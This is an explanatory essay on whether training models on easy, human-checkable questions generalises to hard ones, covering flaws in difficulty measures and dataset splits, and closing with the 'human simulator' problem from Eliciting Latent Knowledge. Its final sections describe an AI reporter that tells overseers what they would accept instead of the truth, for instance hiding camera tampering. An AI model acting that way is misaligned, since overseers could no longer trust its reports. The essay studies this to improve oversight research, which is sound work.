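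These figures are easier to interpret as accuracies. Random guessing scored −0.15 on the hard general instructions and −0.28 on the hard programming tasks. If capability was near 100%, zero-shot accuracy must have been about 65% and 78% respectively. Easy training then raised accuracy on general instructions to roughly 83%, about half of the possible improvement, and lowered accuracy on programming to roughly 72%. Clymer and colleagues built their final benchmark from datasets on which standard fine-tuning generalised poorly and included only these two difficulty pairs, so easy training probably generalised better on the other four.

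A reward model may score well on a hard set without having learned to judge whether a response follows the instruction. Across the paper's 69 tests, most of which vary something other than difficulty, the trained model agreed with the zero-shot method more often (70% of examples) than with the correct label (66%). It may have learned to prefer responses that resemble ordinary internet text, which correct responses often do. In one test, the instructions offered rewards such as $100 for disobeying them, and models trained on ordinary instructions often preferred the disobedient response.

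### How well the measures agree

Researchers usually compare difficulty measures using Spearman correlation, which depends only on how each measure ranks the questions. It is 1 if the rankings are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

Hase and colleagues describe the correlations among their six human measures, and between those and their model-based measure, as fairly low. Kordi and colleagues compared human measures with their IRT difficulties, which come from the answers of thousands of language models. The table gives the correlations they report numerically, including some for two small datasets, GPQA-Extended and IFEval (which tests instruction following).

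| Dataset | Human measure | Correlation with IRT difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | Answer length | 0.56 |
| GSM8K | Number of steps | 0.49 |
| BBH | Question length | 0.42 |
| MATH | Number of steps | −0.08 |
| MuSR | Answer length | −0.13 |
| IFEval | Answer length | −0.14 |
| GPQA-Extended | Answer length | −0.17 |
| MMLU-Pro | Answer length | −0.28 |

The highest correlation, 0.56 for answer length in MATH, is doubtful because it appears in the paper's main text, while a caption in the appendix describes the correlations with answer length as consistently negative. For school level and expert ratings, Kordi and colleagues report weak positive correlations on ARC and mostly no correlation or negative ones on MMLU-Pro. Within each human difficulty level, the questions were spread almost evenly over the ten IRT bins.

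All eight numbers in the table concern length or steps, which are the least direct measures of what people can do. The negative correlation on MMLU-Pro may arise just because calculation problems, which models often got wrong, have short answers.

Kordi and colleagues conclude that human measures of difficulty are poorly suited to studying language models. Hase and colleagues also expect human and model difficulty to differ, but see this as a reason to use human measures, because they want to simulate human supervision. Both positions make sense, for different purposes. A developer choosing training data to improve a model needs to know which questions are difficult for that model, while researchers studying how far human supervision extends need to know which questions people can label.

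### Six disagreements

Kordi and colleagues print six questions whose difficulty level in the dataset is at the opposite end of the scale from their IRT difficulty. One is a third-grade science question that asks what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. The ball speeds up, but the question is in the hardest tenth of ARC by IRT difficulty, and two models with about 70 billion parameters got it wrong. An error in the answer key could also make an easy question appear hard.

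Another question has the label "high school" and is in the hardest tenth of MMLU-Pro. It asks how many voters a pollster must survey for a margin of error of at most 2.5 percentage points at 95% confidence. The calculation is

n = 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.025² ≈ 1,536.6,

which rounds up to 1,537. The ten options include both 1,536 and 1,537, so a small slip in rounding leads to a wrong answer. Some students learn this formula in high school, but most adults would probably get the question wrong. The same is true of a question labelled "easy undergraduate" about which mutation would most affect how a molecule binds to an enzyme.

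The other three questions have advanced labels but were among the easiest for models. A college-level question describes an enzyme that moves a nitrogen group from one molecule to another and asks for its category, which is "transferase". A postgraduate question asks for a distinctive feature of high power impulse magnetron sputtering, a method of coating surfaces, and the correct option mentions short, intense pulses. Someone who knew nothing about either subject could guess both answers from the wording. The third is an eighth-grade question about a negative effect of dams, and two of its wrong options are obviously benefits.

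If a random group of adults answered all six questions, their success rates might well match the IRT difficulties on every question except the one about the ball. School level records when students usually study a topic, not whether the answer options contain clues or traps. Six selected examples can't show how often this happens, but they do show that a question's IRT difficulty can differ from the dataset's label and still reflect how hard people find it.

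When people and the small model differ, the effect on the split depends on which of them finds the question hard. If the small model correctly answers a question that people would get wrong, the question goes into the easy set. The strong model then trains on a label that no human supervisor could have supplied reliably, so the experiment may overstate what human supervision can achieve. If the small model gets a question wrong that people can answer, as with the rolling ball, the question goes into the hard set. Including it makes the test less relevant to questions humans cannot check, because a person could have checked the strong model's answer.

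### How low correlations can mislead

Hase and colleagues found that Llama-2-70b was less accurate on harder questions by every human measure of difficulty they tried, except answer length on MMLU. This supports using models as stand-ins for people and is compatible with low correlations.

Suppose people find 500 questions easy and 500 hard, and a small model gets 90% of the easy ones and 80% of the hard ones right. The model does worse on the questions people find hard, but the correlation between human difficulty and the model's errors is only 0.14. Of the 150 questions the model gets wrong, 50 are easy for people. If the hard set consisted of the questions the model gets wrong, a third of it would therefore be questions that people could answer.

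Correlations are also lower when the questions cover a narrow range of difficulty. Kordi and colleagues calculate them separately for each dataset, and all their MATH problems come from level 5, the hardest. If r is the correlation over a wide range, and a narrower sample has only a fraction u of the original spread (standard deviation) in human difficulty, the correlation in that sample is approximately

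r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

If human and model difficulty have a correlation of 0.6 across a full set of questions, the correlation falls to 0.29 in a subset with 0.4 times the spread in difficulty. The range-restriction formula used here assumes a linear relationship, so it is only a rough guide for rankings. People and models would almost certainly agree much more closely when comparing third-grade science with postgraduate physics than when comparing questions within either.

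Imprecise measures have a similar effect. If difficulty for models correlated at 0.8 with true difficulty for people, but only 30% of the variation in a human measure reflected true difficulty, the observed correlation would be about 0.44. Here the human measures are probably the imprecise ones, because when Kordi and colleagues estimated IRT difficulties from a random quarter of their models, the questions stayed in nearly the same order, with correlations of at least 0.998.

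A narrow range of difficulty can't explain all of the low correlations, though. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, some at high-school and some at college level, and the correlations there are still close to zero or negative. Having only two levels doesn't explain this either, because the correlation would be 0.87 if the two groups were the same size and models found every college question harder than every high-school one.

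### Asking a model, or asking people

Burns and colleagues used the Elo scores from GPT-4's judgements as a rough measure of human difficulty. They compared these scores with human difficulty levels, where a dataset had them, and with weak models' confidence. The measures agreed better on reasoning tasks such as MATH than on some language tasks, where they agreed little. This may be partly because GPT-4 tends to rate longer questions as harder.

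More capable models don't necessarily judge difficulty better. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) tested how well language models judged the difficulty of questions from a large reading and writing exam, using difficulty levels known from test results. GPT-4.1 did best, with a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.578. This statistic measures agreement between ratings and penalises large errors most, with 0 meaning chance agreement and 1 perfect agreement. All the models had trouble recognising hard questions, and the newer GPT 5.4 tended to underestimate difficulty. The paper suggests that as models become more capable, they treat most questions as easy. One exam isn't enough to establish a trend, but the result is a reason to be careful about using a strong model to judge which questions are too hard for people.

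Exam boards usually measure the difficulty of new questions by including them in a real exam without counting them towards the score, according to *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025). They then calculate the proportion of correct answers or fit an IRT model to the results. This is expensive, and researchers have tried to replace it by predicting difficulty from a question's text. *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (2026) compares such predictions with the official IRT difficulties from ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. It also examines whether models adjust their predictions when given information about different groups of students.

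A model that can predict which questions people will miss does not necessarily miss the same ones. It may easily solve a problem and correctly predict that students will find it hard, or fail a problem that it rates as easy. For easy-to-hard splits, the more useful experiment would give small models questions from an exam like ENEM and compare their mistakes with the students' results. Researchers could then measure what share of each model's hard set most students answered correctly, and choose the model whose mistakes are most like the students'.

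The choice of students would also matter, because secondary-school students are a poor stand-in for the specialists who would supervise an advanced AI system. A specialist may need only seconds to answer a question that most teenagers get wrong. Exam results also measure only how hard a question is to answer. To learn how hard the answers are to check, researchers would have to show people proposed answers, some of them wrong, and record how often people judge the answers correctly.

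### Keeping only the questions on which both agree

A simpler precaution is to limit the easy set to questions with a low human difficulty level that the small model gets right, and the hard set to questions with a high human difficulty level that it gets wrong. This would exclude both the ball question and the enzyme question.

Keeping only the questions that are easy under both criteria or hard under both discards a lot of data. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 questions and, under each criterion, calls the lowest 30% easy and the highest 30% hard. Either criterion alone gives two sets of 300. If the two criteria are unrelated, only about 90 questions are easy under both and about 90 are hard under both. With a correlation of 0.3, each set would have about 130, assuming normally distributed difficulties.

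The loss is most serious for the hard set, which is usually small. Hase and colleagues had 603 college-level questions from MMLU. If a small model answered 60% of them correctly and those were removed, 241 would remain. Setting aside 160 to train the ceiling model, as they did for fine-tuning, would leave 81 for the test, and the margin of error would grow from almost five percentage points to about eleven. StrategyQA's 427 hard questions would shrink to 171, leaving 11 for the test. Putting examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning uses fewer hard questions, because the ceiling model then needs only eight or ten. MMLU would still have about 231 questions for testing, with a margin of error of about six and a half points.

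Kordi and colleagues describe a method by Ding and colleagues that selects models instead of questions, so every question stays in the dataset. It also fits an IRT model to leaderboard results, but first searches for a group of language models whose difficulty ranking best matches human annotators' judgements. The search can pick models that match the annotators partly by chance, so the ranking needs to be checked on questions not used in the selection. The ranking also reproduces the annotators' mistakes about what people find hard.

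Requiring people and the small model to agree on which questions are hard changes the kind of question in the test as well as the number. It removes every question that people find hard and the small model finds easy, where a model's abilities differ most from a person's. Future AI systems may differ from their supervisors in this way, so researchers could keep those questions as a separate test set and report its score alongside the main result.

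## Errors caused by sorting questions on a model's mistakes

Whether a small model answers a question correctly depends on its ability, luck, the answer key and surface features of the question, so all of these affect a split based on its mistakes. The resulting errors would remain even if people and small models found the same questions hard. They are largest when the split relies on one model, and pooling results from many models reduces some of them.

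An invented example shows how large these errors can be. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 questions with four options each. A small model answers 600 correctly and picks uniformly at random on the other 400. The answer key is wrong for 5% of the questions in each group. A researcher labels a question easy if the model's answer matches the key.

| Small model | Answer key | Questions | In the easy set | In the hard set |
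|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the answer | Right | 570 | 570 | 0 |
| Knows the answer | Wrong | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Guesses | Right | 380 | 95 | 285 |
| Guesses | Wrong | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 670 | 330 |

### Lucky guesses

A quarter of the 400 guesses match the key, so 100 questions enter the easy set by luck. They make up 15% of the set, although they are no easier for the small model than the 300 it guessed wrong. The strong model trains on these 100 questions with labels from the answer key, 95 of which are correct. It therefore learns the answers to questions that its stand-in supervisor could not have labelled, which may explain some of its success on the hard set. A prompt of ten examples picked at random from the easy set has an 80% chance of including at least one lucky guess (1 − (570/670)¹⁰). With two options instead of four, half the guesses succeed, and lucky guesses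 make up 26% of the easy set.

Researchers can estimate how many answers were lucky, though not which ones. A model that guesses evenly among k options makes k − 1 unlucky guesses for every lucky one, so the number of lucky guesses is roughly the number of wrong answers divided by k − 1. Here that gives 330/3 = 110. The estimate is slightly too high because 30 of the 330 wrong answers were mistakes on questions the small model was able to answer, not unlucky guesses.

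One remedy is to ask each question three times and count it as easy only if the model is right every time. If the guesses were independent, the chance of guessing correctly all three times would be (1/4)³ = 1/64, and only about 6 of the 400 guessed questions would reach the easy set.

Real guesses are not independent, because the model tends to pick the same option each time it answers a question. Suppose that on each of the 400 questions where it guesses, it picks one particular option 90% of the time, and that option is correct for a quarter of these questions. One answer per question still produces 100 lucky guesses. Requiring three correct answers leaves about 400 × 0.25 × 0.9³ = 73, because when that option is correct, the model usually picks it all three times.

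*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measures how closely a model repeats its errors on Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities. The errors in two separate answers from the same model had a correlation of about 0.9 on three datasets and 0.73 on a fourth. If the errors in n answers have correlation r, the answers carry about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.9, three answers carry about as much information as 1.07 independent ones. These were numerical estimates, so the correlation may be different for multiple-choice questions.

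Changing the order of the options helps to remove lucky guesses if the model prefers a letter. A model that always picks A is right in only one of the four rotations of the options, so requiring a correct answer in every rotation removes all its lucky guesses. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for patterns in the right and wrong answers of 24 models. Apart from differences in overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference among letters, and it depended on a single model, Llama-3.2-1B. With about a billion parameters, that model is a size that a researcher might well choose for the small model in a split.

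Rotating the options does not help when the model picks a wrong option because of its content, since the content moves with the option. Rotation also makes the test stricter for questions that the model knows. If the model gives the right answer in 95% of orderings, it is right in all four orderings on only 81% of those questions, so 106 of the 570 fail. It would be a mistake to put these in the hard set, but researchers can leave out questions with mixed results, as they do with questions of medium difficulty.

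### Wrong answer keys

In the invented case, the hard set contains 45 of the 50 questions with wrong keys. The small model can answer 30 of these without guessing, but its correct answers count as mistakes because the keys are wrong. It guesses on the other 15, and its guesses don't match the wrong keys. Wrong keys therefore affect 13.6% of the hard set (45/330), compared with 0.7% of the easy set (5/670). A strong model that answered every question correctly would score only about 86% (285/330) on the hard set.

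As small models improve, questions with wrong answer keys make up a larger share of the hard set. If the small model knew 900 answers and guessed on 100, the hard set would have 120 questions, about 49 of them with wrong keys. A model that answered every question correctly would score 59% on that set.

Wrong answer keys can also make easy training look better than it is. In the invented case, 13.6% of the ceiling model's training labels would be wrong, while almost all of the easy-trained model's labels would be correct. If the wrong labels make the ceiling model less accurate, easy training appears to recover a larger share of the gap.

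An error rate of 5% is realistic. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, cites an estimate by Northcutt and colleagues (2021) that at least 3.3% of labels are wrong on average across ten standard test sets. It also cites a finding that wrong answer keys limit scores on ArabicMMLU, an Arabic multiple-choice test, to about 96%. Some datasets are much worse. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) used an automated auditor on 1,047 medical calculation questions and flagged 26.6% of the answers as likely errors. Developers also often build benchmarks from earlier ones and copy the wrong labels along with the questions, as Land and Bikel (2026) point out in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*.

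Several audits support the prediction that wrong answer keys are more common among the questions models miss. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested twelve models on medical questions. On 107 questions, all twelve models missed the keyed answer, and on 94 of those at least eight chose the same answer. Claude Opus 5.5 audited the keys without seeing any of the models' answers, and a second reviewer then tried to defend each key it had flagged. In 59 of the 94 cases (63%), the second reviewer also rejected the key as wrong, outdated, ambiguous or no better than an alternative. Because the whole audit relied on models, the reviewers may have shared the other models' mistake on some of these questions.

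*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) found a lower rate of wrong answer keys in cybersecurity benchmarks, where official documents often settle the answer. It flagged questions on which at least half the models chose the same answer and the key gave a different one. Of the 998 flagged questions it checked, the key was wrong in 23.8% and right in 65.4%, and most of the rest were uncertain.

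Wrong labels are harder to define when the labels record people's preferences. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) examined test data from HH-RLHF, a collection of human choices between two AI responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the human choice to be wrong in 18.4% of randomly selected pairs. Three other models each disagreed with the human label in 73 to 83% of confirmed errors, so sorting by any of them would put most of these errors in the hard set. But when two further models repeated Gemini's task, they and Gemini all agreed on only 48% of pairs, so many of the "errors" may be matters of opinion.

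The remedy is to correct the keys before sorting. If money is short, checking only the questions that the small model misses is efficient. In the invented case, 330 checks would find 45 of the 50 wrong keys. The other five would stay undetected in the easy set. *Jais 3* reports the same limitation in its own audit, which could not detect faults in questions that all its selected models answered correctly. Checking a random sample of the easy set would give an estimate of how many wrong keys remain there.

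Deleting every question on which models agree on an answer that contradicts the key would be a poor shortcut. In the cybersecurity audit, most of the flagged keys were right. The questions with correct keys show a misconception that many models share and belong in a hard set. The strong model under test should also not be the auditor, because removing questions whenever it disputes the key removes its mistakes and raises its score.

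### The answer the small model rejected

Sorting also reveals information about the correct answers. The small model got every question in the hard set wrong, so if a question has two options, the correct one is the option the model didn't pick. A rule that always chooses that option scores 100% on a hard set of two-option questions without any knowledge of the subject. With four options, ruling out the small model's answer leaves three, so guessing succeeds 33% of the time instead of 25%.

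ARC's Challenge Set reveals information about the answers in the same way, because both sorting algorithms got every question in it wrong. When the algorithms picked different options, someone who knew their choices could exclude both and guess correctly half the time on a four-option question.

A strong model normally doesn't see the small model's answers, so it can't apply the rule directly. Some methods do use those answers, for example by comparing the probabilities that a small and a large model give to each option. Such a method would have an unfair advantage on a hard set chosen from the same small model's mistakes.

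A more common problem is a strong model that tends to agree with the small one. Suppose it knows nothing about a four-option question in the hard set. It picks the small model's option with probability s, and otherwise guesses evenly among the other three. Its expected score is

(1 − s) / 3.

If s is 0.25, it scores 25%, the same as chance. If s is larger, it scores below chance.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) report data in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that can be used to estimate s. They compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas independent random errors would agree a third of the time. In the formula above, the strong model is wrong with probability s + 2(1 − s)/3, and its wrong answer matches the small model's with probability s. Setting the second probability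 to 0.6 times the first gives s = 0.5 and a score of 17%. A researcher who assumed that a model with no knowledge would score 25% would therefore set the baseline eight points too high. This calculation assumes that models agree as often on questions where they have no relevant knowledge as on their other mistakes.

Researchers could prevent the leak by sorting groups of questions instead of single ones. They could group questions by topic or required skill, and call a whole group hard if the small model does badly on it. The hard set then keeps the questions in the group that the small model happened to get right. If the small model guessed on every question in the group, excluding its choice would remove the correct answer a quarter of the time and leave a one-in-three guess otherwise. The expected score would be 0.75 × 1/3 = 25%, so knowing the small model's answers would give no advantage.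 This method needs groups of similarly difficult questions, which not every dataset has.

### Models that share the small model's errors

Because the hard set consists of one model's mistakes, other models lose marks on it in proportion to how many of those mistakes they share. Suppose two strong models are equally accurate overall, each getting 800 of the 1,000 questions right. One is related to the small model and makes 150 of its 200 errors on the hard set, so it scores 180/330 = 55% there. The other is unrelated and makes only 100 of its errors there, so it scores 230/330 = 70%.

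Models can share errors because developers trained them on similar text, built one from the other, or used the same architecture. Shared errors are a particular concern for easy-to-hard splits because researchers often choose the small and strong models from the same family.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested the effect directly in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They studied adversarial filtering, which makes a test harder by removing the questions that are easy for a chosen model, called the adversary. They used AFLite, which trains many simple classifiers on the adversary's internal representations, each on a different random part of the data. It removes the questions that most of these classifiers answer correctly, then repeats the process on the remaining questions. The questions left at the end resemble the hard set of an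 easy-to-hard split.

The researchers used each of 18 models in turn as the adversary, and tested all 18 on the questions that remained after filtering. Stronger adversaries left harder questions for every model. On MNLI, a task with three possible answers about whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80 and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest adversary, none scored above 45%.

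However, the models' ranking also changed with the adversary. A model usually fell several places when it was its own adversary, and none rose. The researchers had fine-tuned the tested models separately from the copies used for filtering, so the shared errors must have come mainly from pretraining.

They found a similar effect in ANLI, whose questions people wrote to fool a particular model. In the second and third rounds of writing, that model was RoBERTa-Large. A new copy of it, fine-tuned on ordinary data, scored well below chance on those rounds, while most other models scored close to chance. The formula above predicts this for a model that shares the biases of the one that selected the questions.

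These models had between 45 million and 1.5 billion parameters, and nearly all predated the current generation of language models. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in newer ones. They compared 349 models on questions from the leaderboard that Kordi and colleagues also used. The models' errors agreed 42% of the time on average, compared with the 12.7% expected if errors were random. Agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same company and a further 7.6 points higher for those with the same architecture.

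Choosing an unrelated small model therefore reduces the problem but does not remove it. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models share more of their errors, even when they come from different companies and have different architectures. Errors in the answer keys may account for part of this. If two models both give the correct answer to a question whose key is wrong, they are counted as making the same mistake, and this happens more often between accurate models.

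*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* suggests that wrong answer keys are not the main cause of shared errors, at least for numerical estimates. It flagged 5.5% of its answer keys as possibly wrong, and removing them changed the models' shared error by only 5.3%. Unlike Kim and colleagues, it found no clear difference between models of the same family and others. Different models' errors had a correlation of about 0.6 on its main dataset, so even unrelated models made similar errors.

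Phang and colleagues suggest using a varied group of adversaries, which would spread the penalty over several models. A majority vote among small models can still preserve a misconception they share. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority answer of 15 models was correct on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Using several adversaries would not fix doubtful labels either. In Phang and colleagues' experiments, filtering with stronger models left questions on which human annotators agreed less, because the labels were wrong, the questions were ambiguous or the answers were difficult.

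Researchers can measure how often two models make the same mistakes before using them. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) samples five answers per question from each model and pairs the two models' answers. Among the pairs with at least one wrong answer, it calculates the share in which both models gave the same wrong answer. A researcher could compute this share for the strong model and each candidate small model, then choose the small model with the lowest share. Repeating the experiment with another small model would show whether the result depends on that choice.

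### Shortcuts that the easy set teaches

A small model may answer a question correctly because of a surface cue, such as a wrong option that looks absurd or a correct one that repeats words from the question. Sorting puts these questions in the easy set, so a strong model trained there may learn to follow the cue instead of working out the answer. The cue fails more often in the hard set, because the questions it helped the small model answer are in the easy set.

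Sorting questions by whether a model answers them correctly can create a shortcut that the full dataset did not contain. Suppose a small model knows the answers to 600 of 1,000 two-option questions and always picks the longer option on the other 400. The longer option is correct in half of each group, so length does not predict the answer in the full dataset. The easy set gets the 600 questions the model knows and the 200 it guesses correctly, so the longer option is correct in 500 of its 800 questions. The hard set gets the remaining 200 questions, and the longer option is wrong in all of them.

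A strong model that learns to prefer longer options from this easy set will do worse on the hard set. A model trained on hard questions can learn to pick the shorter option and score 100% without understanding the subject. Training on easy questions then appears to recover little of the gap, even if difficulty itself made no difference. Lucky guesses and wrong answer keys can have the opposite effect, so researchers can't assume these errors will make easy training look better or worse overall.

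One test for shortcuts is to show a model the answer options without the question. If it scores well above chance, the options contain clues to the answer. Researchers can run this test separately on the easy and hard sets. They can also train a simple classifier on features such as option length to see which features predict the answer, then balance those features within each set.

### Questions with both easy and hard patterns

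Some easy questions may still teach a model what it needs for hard ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024) explains how by distinguishing easy patterns, which weak and strong models can both use, from hard patterns, which only a strong model can use. An example may contain either kind of pattern or both, and the paper defines overlap density as the share of examples that contain both.

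*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Song and Yun, 2025) illustrates a similar distinction with photographs of dogs. A face is easy to recognise, while a tail is harder because it takes up little of the image. A weak model can label a photo correctly if it shows a face. If the photo also shows a tail, a strong model trained on that label can learn that tails belong to dogs, and later recognise a dog from its tail alone. It cannot learn this from a photo that shows only the face.

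Shin and colleagues developed this account for weak-to-strong training, where the weak model supplies the labels. For easy-to-hard splits, it implies that the easy set should consist mostly of questions with only easy patterns and questions with both easy and hard patterns, and the hard set mostly of questions with only hard patterns. How well training on easy questions generalises to hard ones should then depend more on the number of easy questions that contain both patterns than on the total number of easy questions.

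A small invented model shows why. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and give each example two features, e and h, for the easy and hard patterns. A feature equals y if its pattern is present and 0 if it isn't, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. A simple probe can set each weight to the average of y times that feature over the training examples. If every training example has the easy pattern and a share d also has the hard one, the weights are approximately 1 and d. On test examples with only the hard pattern, the probe's accuracy is

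Φ(d / (0.5 √(1 + d²))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 100 examples that contain both patterns and 100 that contain only the easy one, d is 0.5 and accuracy is 81%. Adding 800 more easy-only examples lowers d to 0.1 and accuracy to 58%. The extra examples are correctly labelled, but they lead the probe to rely on a feature that is absent from the hard questions.

Shin and colleagues saw a similar effect in their artificial data. Adding examples with only easy patterns did not improve accuracy on examples with only hard patterns. Performance dropped considerably when at least 30% of the examples meant to contain both kinds of pattern contained only the easy kind, because the model relied too much on easy patterns.

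The researchers also tested real language tasks, using a weak model with half a billion parameters to label data for a strong model with 8 billion. Real questions aren't labelled by pattern, so the researchers estimated which patterns each one contained. They classed examples on which the weak model had low confidence as hard-only. Among the rest, they classed examples as containing both patterns if their internal representations most resembled those of the hard-only examples. They then varied the share of examples with both patterns in training sets of a fixed size. Across 19 datasets, the strong model's improvement over the weak one generally increased with that share. The strong model could do worse than the weak one when the set had too few of these examples, but it approached the accuracy of a strong model trained on correct labels when there were enough.

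The estimated shares differ greatly between datasets. In a set of Amazon reviews, about 3,850 of 5,000 training examples contained both patterns and 744 contained only the easy one. In PAWS, which asks whether two similarly worded sentences mean the same thing, 663 contained both and 1,808 only the easy one. If researchers put everything except the hard-only examples in the easy set, both patterns would appear in 84% of the easy reviews but only 27% of the easy PAWS questions. If this account is right, easy-to-hard generalisation should therefore be better on the reviews.

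Researchers could test this without weak labels. They could take two samples of equal size from an easy set, one with a high estimated share of questions containing both patterns and one with a low share, train a model on each with correct labels, and compare the scores on the hard set. Lucky guesses by the model used to sort the questions would complicate the comparison, because they put questions with only the hard pattern into the easy set, and training on these teaches the hard pattern directly.

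The evidence for the account is still indirect. Similar internal representations may reflect a shared topic or style rather than a shared pattern. Oh and colleagues prove that weak-to-strong training can succeed in a simplified setting, but they assume that examples with both the easy and the hard signal are common enough relative to examples with only the hard one. The account is also less relevant when a strong model has already learned the hard pattern in pretraining and easy examples only have to elicit it.

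### Topic, length and answer balance

Easy and hard questions often differ in ways mostly unrelated to difficulty. Suppose a dataset contains 600 biology questions, 450 of them easy, and 400 mathematics questions, 100 of them easy. The easy set is 82% biology and the hard set is 67% mathematics. Suppose also that training raises accuracy by ten points on the subject that makes up most of the training set and by four points on the other, regardless of difficulty. Training on the easy set then raises accuracy by ten points on the 150 hard biology questions and by four points on the 300 hard mathematics questions.

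Easy training adds an average of (150 × 10 + 300 × 4) / 450 = 6 points, and hard training adds (150 × 4 + 300 × 10) / 450 = 8 points. Easy training therefore seems to recover only 75% of the gap, even though difficulty had no effect.

Matching removes this difference. The researcher keeps equal numbers of easy and hard questions from each subject, here 150 of each in biology and 100 of each in mathematics. Both sets then have 250 questions and are 60% biology, but this discards half the dataset. The researcher could instead keep all 450 hard questions for testing and match only the training set to them. Because the hard set is one-third biology, the training set could have 50 easy biology questions and all 100 easy mathematics questions.

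Question length needs similar treatment, but its relation to difficulty varies between datasets, so researchers have to check it in each one. They can divide questions into bands by length and match within each band, though matching on both topic and length leaves fewer questions in each group.

A small model's bias towards one answer can also unbalance the sets. Suppose 1,000 yes-or-no questions have 500 correct answers of each kind, and the answer key has no errors. The small model reliably gets 600 right, half of each kind, and answers "yes" to 80% of the other 400, whatever the correct answer is. Of those 400, it gets 160 "yes" questions and 40 "no" questions right, and these go into the easy set. The hard set gets the remaining 40 "yes" and 160 "no" questions, so always answering "no" would score 80% on it. Keeping 40 of each kind brings this down to 50%, but leaves only 80 hard questions.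 Balancing doesn't remove the leak from the small model's answers, because giving the opposite answer each time would still score 100%.

On multiple-choice questions, the researcher can correct an imbalance between letters without losing any data, by shuffling the options again after sorting.

Matching can also remove some of the difference in difficulty that the experiment needs. Requiring many steps may make a mathematics problem both longer and harder. If researchers match closely on length, the remaining hard problems may be only slightly harder than the easy ones. It makes sense to match on features that shouldn't affect difficulty, such as the position of the correct answer, and to report results with and without matching on features that might.

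## What uncheckable questions have that the splits lack

Suppose a researcher fixes every error described so far, so that the answer key is right, no lucky guesses reach the easy set, and the easy and hard questions match in topic and length. A strong model trained on the easy set then answers 95% of the hard set correctly. The model still might not tell the truth about questions people cannot check, because the score does not show which rule it learned.

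At least two rules fit the easy questions: "give the true answer" and "give the answer people would accept". People can check easy questions and accept only true answers to them, so the two rules give the same answers until they are applied to questions that people misjudge. For example, a model that had learned to predict the answers of hurried labellers would call 8,051 prime, as they would, even if it could find the factors 83 and 97.

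### The direct translator and the human simulator

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) illustrate the problem using an imaginary building where an AI system operates the equipment that guards a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what a camera will show after a proposed series of actions. People watch the predicted video and approve the plan if the diamond still seems to be in place, so they would also approve a plan that swapped the diamond for a fake or tampered with the camera so that it still showed the diamond. To predict the video correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in its computations. This is its latent knowledge, which the researchers want the system to report.

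The first training strategy considered in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" is easy-to-hard generalisation. The reporter, a second output added to the predictor, answers questions using the predictor's internal computations. It is trained only on situations simple enough for people to be sure what happened, such as those where a much weaker AI operates the equipment. According to the paper, it is plausible that the reporter would then answer honestly about complicated plans too, since the most natural way to answer may be to translate the predictor's information into human language.

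Christiano and colleagues call a reporter that does this the direct translator. Their counterexample is the human simulator, which works out what a person would conclude from the same video and actions and reports that instead. In the training situations the person's conclusions are correct, so both reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. The loss therefore does not favour the honest one. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, an Astral Codex Ten essay for general readers, compares the outcome to a coin flip.

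Even a few human mistakes in the easy set's labels make training more likely to produce a human simulator, which predicts what people would answer, instead of a direct translator, which gives the true answer. If people mislabel 100 of 10,000 training examples, a perfect human simulator matches every label, while a perfect direct translator matches only 9,900.

The argument shows that training on easy questions can fail, but not how often it would. Christiano and colleagues want a strategy that works in the worst case, so for them one coherent scenario in which a method fails is enough to reject it. They say it isn't obvious which reporter would result from training.

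### Why ordinary hard sets seldom separate the two rules

A hard set can expose a human simulator only on questions where the answer people accept differs from the answer key. On most exam questions the two match, because people wrote the key, and textbooks and websites repeat the same answers. Correct labels on easy questions could have come from a bright ten-year-old, a professor or someone who is never wrong. A hard set of college questions can show that the model isn't imitating the ten-year-old, but a model that imitates the professor will still score very well.

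Suppose that most specialists accept a wrong answer on 25 of 500 hard questions, and the answer key is right. A model that always gives the specialists' answer scores 95%, and so does a model that aims at the truth but makes 25 ordinary mistakes. To tell them apart, the researcher would have to identify the 25 questions beforehand and report the results on them separately.

The small model doesn't create the conflict either, because the strong model is not normally shown its answers and has had little training in predicting them. Burns and colleagues describe a similar weakness in their weak-to-strong experiments. Their strong models had not learned to imitate small models during pretraining. Although the training rewarded copying the small supervisor's errors, larger strong models copied fewer of them than smaller strong models did. Future models will probably be very good at predicting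 what people think and say, because they learn from human text. Burns and colleagues therefore expect imitation to be a bigger problem with human supervisors than it was in their experiments.

### Models that answer falsely for Bob

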